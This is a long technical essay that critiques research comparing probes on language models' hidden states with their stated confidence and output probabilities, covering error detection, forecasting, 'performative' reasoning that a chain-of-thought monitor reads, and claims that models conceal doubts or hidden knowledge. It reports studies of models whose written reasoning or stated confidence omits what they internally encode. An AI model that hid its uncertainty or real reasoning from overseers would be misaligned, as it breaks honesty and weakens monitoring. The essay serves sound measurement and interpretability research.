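### Why the comparison is uneven

Kale's probes learned from about 1,080 graded answers in each domain, and Kale chose the layer with the lowest calibration error on validation data. The models got a prompt and no graded examples. A probe can therefore learn that a model usually fails on long sums, while the model hasn't seen how its own answers were graded. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence is also sensitive to how researchers ask for it, yet most benchmarks use a single template.

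Ties put the self-report at a further disadvantage. Models often use only the top of a rating scale. If every rating is 4 or 5 out of 5, then

AUROC = ½ + ½ (a − b)

where a is the share of correct answers rated 5 and b is the share of wrong answers rated 5. With 87% and 55%, the AUROC is 0.66. In 54% of the pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, both have the same rating. If a finer scale put 70% of those tied pairs in the right order, the AUROC would rise to 0.77.

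A user who sees only the ratings can't break the ties, so the 0.66, which counts ties against the model, is a fair measure of how useful the ratings are to that user, but not of what the model could report on a finer scale.

The comparison favors the probe most on calibration, because training a logistic regression fits its probabilities to observed frequencies. A researcher can fit the self-report to observed frequencies too, by replacing each confidence the model states with the share of answers at that confidence that were correct. This correction hardly changes the AUROC, but it can remove much of the calibration error.

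A fairer test of whether the hidden states contain information missing from the text compares the probe with a second language model instead of the first model's self-report. Researchers fine-tune the second model on the same labels as the probe and give it the question and everything the first model has written up to the point where the probe reads the hidden state. If the second model does as well as the probe, the information is available in the visible text. If it does worse, the probe has found something that the second model could not extract from the text, although a better model might. Before generation, the visible text is just the prompt, so the second model serves as a strong prompt-only baseline.

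### A probe on finished reasoning

One of the widest gaps comes from Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who write that models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in them. They gave nine open models problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A logistic regression then predicted from the hidden state at the last token of the complete reasoning whether the answer was wrong. They trained it on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROCs were:

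| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Probability of the written tokens | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

This probe judges a solution only after the model has finished writing it. The study's text classifier uses only the first step of the reasoning, so the gap between 0.953 and 0.674 does not show whether a trained reader could find the same errors in the full text.

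Qwen2.5-3B also had the highest of the five test scores that Yuan and colleagues report. The others were 0.724, 0.737, 0.811 and 0.852. For the remaining four models, they give only cross-validation scores on the 100 training problems, which they had also used to choose the layer. Those scores can be far too high. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 0.918 in cross-validation but only 0.724 on the test problems.

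Confidence ratings averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for wrong reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues call nearly identical. If every rating was a 4 or 5, then 87% of the ratings for correct reasoning and 55% of those for wrong reasoning were 5s. This is the example above, and its AUROC of 0.66 is close to the 0.674 they measured. The ratings therefore carry some information, and ties probably explain much of the low AUROC.

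To look for an earlier signal, they probed the hidden state after the first reasoning step. The probe's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a TF-IDF classifier trained on the words of that step. They call the difference of 0.197 the "concealment gap". But the hidden state can include information from the whole problem through attention, while the classifier received only the first step. The classifier would also be poor at extracting information from those words if it had as few training examples as the probe.

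The sample is also small. One table gives 0.787 for 200 problems, while another gives the same figure for 89 problems, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. At the lower end of that interval, the gap would be 0.04.

Problem difficulty probably explains part of the probe's success. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.953. The same calculation gives about 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. These estimates are rough because only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions.

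### Four attempts to use the error signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the answers in four ways. They steered the model away from the probe's error direction, used the probe to choose among several solutions, asked the model to revise its work, and inserted hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts (*activation patching*).

| Intervention | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
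|---|---|---|
| Steering, at the best of five strengths | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random choice 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random choice 72%, majority vote 75%) |
| Revising every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Revising, with the probe choosing between the two versions | 60% → 60% | 70% → 70% |
| Patching: replacing states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
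| Patching: blending the two states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Subtracting the error direction on the same problems | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The probe did not choose well among 12 solutions, which is consistent with the comparison within problems. A probe that mainly recognises hard problems is little help in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

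The patching results are weak evidence about the error signal, because patching transplants everything else in the hidden state too, into a computation where it may not fit. Subtracting the error direction is more specific, and the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47% when this was done. That would be a change from 5 to 7 correct out of 15 problems, too few to be strong evidence for or against an effect. Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy in these experiments, so the results also don't show whether the signal affects the model's stated confidence.

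### A trained reader of the same text

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes the fairer test. It examines Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions are synthetic logic problems. A linear probe reads hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only replies that had not yet stated an answer. On 412 test replies, 45 of them wrong, the results were:

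| Predictor of a correct answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, reading the text | 0.770 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| TF-IDF, reading the text | 0.641 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 |
| Probability of the written tokens | 0.515 |

If the researcher had compared the probe only with TF-IDF, the result would have looked like the gap that Yuan and colleagues found. DeBERTa, a model built for understanding text, closed that gap. The fine-tuned Qwen model's poor result shows that a larger or newer text model isn't necessarily better at this task. Even DeBERTa's score was unstable. When the researcher graded replies by the first answer they stated instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

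The results were less favourable to the probe on a second set of 1,164 harder questions. DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.701 and the probe 0.683. Token probabilities combined with six facts about each question, such as the number of proof steps, did about as well as the probe, at 0.681. Adding the hidden states to those features raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109). Adding only the pre-generation state to the facts about the question raised the AUROC by just 0.026, with an interval that also included zero.

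Question difficulty can't explain why a probe scores a right reply higher than a wrong reply to the same question. The probe did this in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had found something beyond difficulty. TF-IDF scored the right reply higher in 75%. In most pairs the wrong reply went on to state its answer sooner, and both predictors may have picked up early signs of a hurried reply.

### Predicting success before the reasoning

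In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve mathematics problems by chain of thought, using the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model generated anything. Their probe is a neural network with three hidden layers, so it isn't linear. For the baseline, they gave the same kind of network the output of BERT, an older text encoder. Each test set had 1,000 problems, half of which the model solved, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

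| Problems | Llama: probe | Llama: BERT | Mistral: probe | Mistral: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Chinese school exercises | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe did better in all six cases. But with 1,000 test problems, an accuracy near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and three of the six differences are about that size or smaller. BERT is also only moderately good at processing mathematical text, so a stronger encoder might have narrowed the gap further.

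The prediction doesn't require the model to have an answer already. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama 30% of the way through its reasoning on Olympiad problems and told it to answer if it already knew the answer. Its reply matched its eventual answer in only 21 of 100 cases. The hidden state before the reasoning could therefore reflect how hard the problem is for the model without containing anything like a solution.

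In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after the model had written four tokens of reasoning. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would therefore have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe found more than this difference in difficulty, since it scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. David's baselines, the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the text so far, reached at most 0.59, but David did not include problem difficulty as a baseline.

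David cut replies off at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. Many of these were probably labelled failures because the model ran out of room. If so, the probe partly predicts which problems need a long reply. Token limits can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In the looped-model study, 60.6% of answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could grade were correct.

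### Forecasts with a stated probability

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events. Each prompt contains a question and usually some news articles. The model reasons, answers and states a probability that its answer is right. Their main probe uses hidden states from the prompt and most of the reasoning, as well as how the entries of those states vary together. It is therefore not a linear probe in the usual sense, and it uses states from after the model has started generating.

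On 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.756, and the model's stated probability had an AUROC of 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an average error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues describe the overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". For this model, the main problem is the scale of the stated numbers. They rank the forecasts as well as the probe does, and a conversion table that turned 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 would remove much of the error without access to hidden states. The researchers tried such a correction in a separate experiment on mathematics, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence. The corrected self-report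 had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe was better at ranking.

In two GLM models that the researchers had not trained for forecasting, however, the probe did better than the models' stated probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.768 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for the stated probabilities. After the researchers excluded reasoning that gave away the answer or the probability, the probe's advantage was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that just included zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. The Eternis model had been trained on questions whose prompts include a scoring rule for the stated probability. That training may be why its stated probabilities did about as well as the probe, though the models differ in other ways too.

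Much of this information was present before the model began reasoning. Probes on the Eternis model's states up to the end of the prompt reached about 0.76. The model's stated confidence was also largely determined by then. When the researchers made the 32B version skip its reasoning, the confidence it stated had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning.

They also tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one article at a time and averaged the stated probability over three runs. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the text of the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt, and the researchers treat these cases as hidden influence.

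Some of the differences may be noise. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 0.05 about half the time even if the article has no effect. An article with no effect would also leave the reasoning unchanged.

A probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107 cases, but the forecasts may still have changed by chance. A probe applied to the reasoning in a particular run can predict that run's forecast whether the article or chance caused the change.

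The model's reasoning looked better when the researchers added evidence. They inserted a misleading article into each of 489 prompts. For 81.2% of the questions, the forecast followed the article and the reasoning cited it. For only 12 questions (2.5%), the forecast followed the article but the reasoning didn't mention it.

### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which answer a model would choose, right or wrong. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At points throughout the reasoning, they compared three predictors of the final answer: a probe, the answer the model gave when they cut its reasoning short, and a monitor (another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the reasoning so far).

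A linear probe on single hidden states predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer letter with 31.85% accuracy, averaged over all positions, only slightly better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier position before applying a linear classifier, reached 87.98%.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall questions, the attention probe and the interrupted model were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In one example, the probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictors started with low accuracy and improved together for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues call the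 reasoning on the easier questions "performative".

The monitor's instructions widened the gap. It was told not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed the model leaning towards an option. The probe had no such restriction and had learned from the model's past answers. A monitor free to answer the question would probably have done much better on the easy set. If two models each get 90% of the questions right, they choose the same letter at least 80% of the time, even if neither reads the other's reasoning. An outsider could therefore often guess the model's early answer to an easy question from the prompt.

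The written reasoning also contained signs of confidence. When the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in its other replies. A reader trained on such signs might do better than a monitor that only looks for a preferred option.

A model can waste tokens by continuing to reason after a probe can predict its answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, writes in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" describes a mismatch and is not meant to imply deception.

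### From unsaid to concealed

A model conceals its doubts only if it could report them and doesn't. A gap between a probe's prediction and the model's self-report can also have other causes.

Weak text baselines are also a problem before generation, when the only text is the prompt. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a baseline in which another model reads the question. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token of a question to predict either the same model's success or another model's. Over the full test sets, the best probe on another model's states usually did as well as the probe on the model's own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that read finished answers. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's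 answers were correct.

Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement hid a real difference. They therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics.

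The result on factual questions is evidence that a model's state contains something specific to that model. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the way the questions were selected puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If that probe learned to rely on signs that the other model would succeed, those signs would mislead it on every question in the subset. Either way, much of what a probe predicts can also be predicted from another model.

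A second explanation is lack of access, meaning that a hidden state may contain a signal that the computation behind the stated number doesn't use. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) proposes something like this for tasks where an error has corrupted an intermediate step. A probe detects the corruption, while the stated confidence mostly depends on whether the output looks plausible. The stated number may also track something other than correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later give its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

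The model may also never have been trained to report the signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a linear probe at the boundary between the reasoning and the answer did better than the model's stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of calibration and ranking. It proposes training the model to state the probe's estimate. If that training succeeds, it would show that the model can learn to report the signal, but not that it could do so before, because the training might have created the connection between the signal and the model's stated confidence.

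Testing for concealment would require varying the model's incentive to report its confidence accurately. Suppose a model states low confidence in its weak answers when the prompt rewards accurate estimates, but high confidence in the same answers when the prompt rewards sounding sure. The model can then evidently produce the more accurate report, so lack of access and lack of training would no longer explain why it doesn't do so under the second prompt. A gap in AUROC between a probe and a single confidence prompt cannot distinguish concealment from lack of access or lack of training.

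## Whether the signal already appears in the model's output probabilities

A model writes YES whether it gives that word a probability of 0.98 or 0.51. A probe that is more accurate than the model's written answers may therefore have found only information that the output probabilities already contain.

For a question with two possible answers, the obvious number to check is the *output margin*, the difference between the two logits:

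m = u(YES) − u(NO)

If the software allows only these two answers and picks the more probable one, the model answers YES when the margin m is above zero and NO when it is below. Like a probe's score, m is a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, but its weights come from the model's training instead of from labelled examples.

A probe can beat the margin without beating a classifier that uses all the logits. Qwen3-1.7B computes about 152,000 logits from the 2,048 entries of its final state. Unless the logits are redundant in an unusual way, a few thousand of them are enough to solve for those entries exactly, so a linear classifier with all the logits could do anything a linear probe on the final state can. In practice, researchers compare a probe with a few numbers from the output, and the result depends on which numbers they pick.

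In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that take images as well as text, and asked whether each picture contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes on different numbers of logits for the first answer token. Probes trained on the logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly predicted things that affect the answer, such as noise in the picture. With more logits, the probes could also predict an object's size and material when the question had mentioned neither.

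### The claim of hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether models' answers were correct. Their best probes read the state at the words that make an answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They also tested a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and several scores based on output probabilities. One of those was P(True), the probability that the model calls its own answer true. The AUROCs for two of their models were:

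| Questions | Model | Probe before the answer | Probe at the key answer words | Best output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Winobias, on pronouns | Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Winobias, on pronouns | Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

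The pre-generation probe clearly beats the output scores only on Winobias, though the output scores have the advantage of coming from the finished answer. The probes at the answer words did better on every dataset, but such probes rarely beat the best output score when Orgad and colleagues tested them on datasets they had not been trained on.

The claim that models know more than they show rests mainly on a different experiment. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They concluded that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. But they compared the probe only with greedy decoding, a random choice and a majority vote. A majority vote has to fail on questions selected because the model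 nearly always gives the same wrong answer. None of the three methods chooses the answer with the best output score, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe used information missing from the output probabilities.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into a measurement. For each question they collect correct and wrong candidate answers, score every candidate, and calculate

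K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

K is the AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can use its hidden states. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a statistically significantly higher average K than any external score.

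One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, P(True) did so in five, and a linear probe did so in all eight.

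The full test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe read the state after the question and a candidate answer, so it scored existing answers rather than making predictions before the model answered. Its K was higher than that of the best external score, which was always P(True), for all three models on all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

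Since K only compares answers to the same question, the question's difficulty or topic can't explain this gap. The training labels might explain some of it, because the probe learned from graded answers, while P(True) and the answer's probability involved no such training. A classifier trained on the same labels, using either both output scores or only the text of the candidate answer, would have been a stronger baseline. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, although their definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible one.

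For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list. The probe helped much less in choosing among answers the models had generated. The sampled answer with the highest probe score was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the one with the highest probability. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* describes a similar problem in Gemini 3 and GPT-5, based only on their behaviour. It attributes many of their factual errors to failures to recall facts that the models encode.

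### A model that answers YES every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where a model's correct judgement is lost before it answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were valid conclusions made invalid by one change, usually from a positive statement to a negative one or the reverse. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

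A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure that was not in its training data. The output margin, which is the difference between two logits and needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. So most of what the probe found was already in the model's output.

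The probe on this model read the hidden state at the answer token, after the model had answered. That token was always YES, so the probe could not infer the label from the token alone.

Villuri and colleagues also checked how much of the signal came from logic. A score based on the words shared by the conclusion and premises reached an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder reached 0.642. A probe still reached 0.817 when they removed the premises from the prompt, so invalid conclusions could often be identified from the conclusions alone. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

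### The threshold offset

A margin can rank conclusions well and still produce the same answer every time. Suppose six conclusions have these margins:

| Conclusions | Margins | Probability of YES, if NO is the only alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.0, 3.6, 2.8 | 98%, 97%, 94% |
| Invalid | 3.0, 2.2, 1.6 | 95%, 90%, 83% |

In eight of the nine pairs, the valid conclusion has the higher margin, so the AUROC is 0.89. But all six margins are above zero, so the model answers YES to all six and gets three right. The margins average about 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so their mean is 3.6 standard deviations above zero, where the answer would change. This distance is the *threshold offset*. Subtracting 2.5 from each margin changes the answer to NO for two of the invalid conclusions, which makes five of the six answers right. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

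For Qwen3-0.6B, the offset was 4.6 standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This is about the highest accuracy that a threshold on the margin can reach, because an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 80% if the margins in each group are normally distributed with equal spread. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the new threshold recovered most of the difference.

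Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labelled examples, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. They moved the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than a new threshold alone could have achieved.

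The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of five models with different wordings, answer labels and option orders. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's AUROC varied much less. A threshold chosen for one wording worked only partly for another.

Arbitrary labels could reverse the margin's ranking. When the 4B model was prompted to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

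### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to find out why. They distinguish three cases:

- *Miscalibrated*: the margin ranks the examples well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. A new threshold repairs the answers.
- *Concealed*: a probe ranks the examples well, but the margin does not. A new threshold is no help, and recovering the judgement requires access to the hidden states.
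- *Absent*: neither ranks them well, so there is nothing for a linear probe to recover.

A model can be partly in one case and partly in another. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems, with some concealment, since the probe still beats the margin by 0.076. In larger models from the same family, little concealment remains:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
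| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The other rows show that its judgement was no worse.

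For the 4B and 8B models, the probe read the last prompt token, the same position where the model computes the margin, before any output. For the 0.6B model, it read the next position, after another pass through the layers. Some of the 0.6B model's larger gap may come from that extra processing.

Even a gap of 0.010 has some practical value. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe got 52 of those right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it also misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly.

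Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their comparison would find a gap where the model had computed nothing useful. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not indicate the answer. The 0.6B model again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which they classify as absence.

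On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a smaller version of the logic result. It looks closer to concealment under their own definitions, because the margin is not far above chance and the probe's advantage, 0.118, is larger than on the logic problems.

They conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their logic results support this for yes-or-no questions with exact labels, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the threshold offset can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so adding a constant to every margin wouldn't change it. In that study, P(True) corresponds to the margin, and the probe ranked answers better than P(True) did.

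When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions to logic problems themselves, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, predicted correctness on new data better than any probe on the states before the answer.

### Adding hidden states to a strong output baseline

Even when a probe and an output score perform equally well, they may catch different errors. Researchers can measure what the hidden states add with a form of conditional probing, which compares the AUROC of a predictor that uses all the available output information with the AUROC of one that also uses the hidden states.

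Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In one task, the model had to give the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions. The output baseline combined the prompt, the answer, its length and format, token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. The hidden states came from the tokens of the answer, so the results apply to finished answers.

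| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Adding hidden states improved the score in all four cases, with 95% intervals for the gain above zero. Used alone, they scored highest on the identifier task, where adding them helped least. Much of this contrast arises because the baseline on that task was already close to perfect. A gain of 0.002 over a baseline of 0.989 closes about 14% of the gap to a perfect score, while a gain of 0.060 over 0.747 closes about 24%.

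The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama's replies often included an explanation of the chosen answer. When Li and colleagues added the full text of these replies to the multiple-choice baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers from the baseline, the gain rose, but the combined predictor got worse. A large gain may therefore just reflect a baseline that lacked useful information.

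Agreement between samples can make a probe redundant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used a probe on early reasoning to decide which questions the model should leave unanswered. The probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how much several answers to the same question agreed.

### A confidence score that leaves out the answer

A weak output baseline can also make hidden states look much more informative than they are. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) gave two models programming tasks with programs that the models had written, and asked whether each program was correct, Yes or No. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the verdict, predicted whether the verdict would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.829,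 while the probability of the verdict had an AUROC of only 0.569.

In the first of the study's three data splits, 80.4% of the programs passed their tests, but the model answered Yes for only 44.6%. These figures and the model's balanced accuracy of 62.8% imply that its Yes verdicts were right 89% of the time and its No verdicts only 27%. A predictor that used only the word the model was about to write would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81 for predicting whether the verdict was right. The confidence baseline ignores this information because it treats a 90% Yes and a 90% No as equally reliable. Most of the probe's apparent advantage could come from detecting the verdict, which can also be read from the output margin.

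The other results fit this explanation. On BigCodeBench, a second benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B accepted about as many programs as passed. There, a rule that treats every Yes verdict as right and every No verdict as wrong would have an AUROC of about 0.47, and the probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.478. The second model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, accepted about the right share of programs on LiveCodeBench, and its probe scored 0.699, only slightly better than the 0.672 for its confidence. A fairer output baseline would be trained on the same labels as the probe to predict how reliable each verdict is at each level of confidence.

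Campos and colleagues also used the probes to predict whether the program itself was correct, which allows a more direct comparison with the probability of Yes. On LiveCodeBench, the probe scored 0.844 and the probability of Yes 0.815 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.793 and 0.723 for GPT-OSS-20B. When they trained the GPT-OSS probe on LiveCodeBench and tested it on BigCodeBench, its score fell to 0.575, below the 0.648 for the probability of Yes. An output probability needs little or no fitting to a particular dataset, which helps when the tasks change.

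### When the output answers a different question

The margin in the logic experiment already gives the model's answer to the same question the probe was trained to answer, so the probe can add little. Hidden states can add more when the output score depends on several things and the researcher is interested in only one of them.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Claim Laundering*, using decision models, which choose an agent's next action in a single pass without writing any text. The input contains a goal, a record of what the agent has done and a description of what it can currently observe. The record can be wrong; in one example, it includes turning on Wi-Fi, but the screen shows that the Wi-Fi is still off.

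The researchers built matched inputs that differed only in the record or only in the observation. The tasks covered phone apps, a simulated household (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). When an action had failed but the record showed it as successful, the four main models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task.

For the three open models, the researchers trained linear probes at the position where the model reads out its choice. The label was whether the last action had worked. The fairest comparison uses only inputs whose record claims success, since the record then gives nothing away:

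| Task | AUROC of the model's own score | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Household tasks | 0.72 to 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Online shopping | 0.53 to 0.65 | 1.00 |

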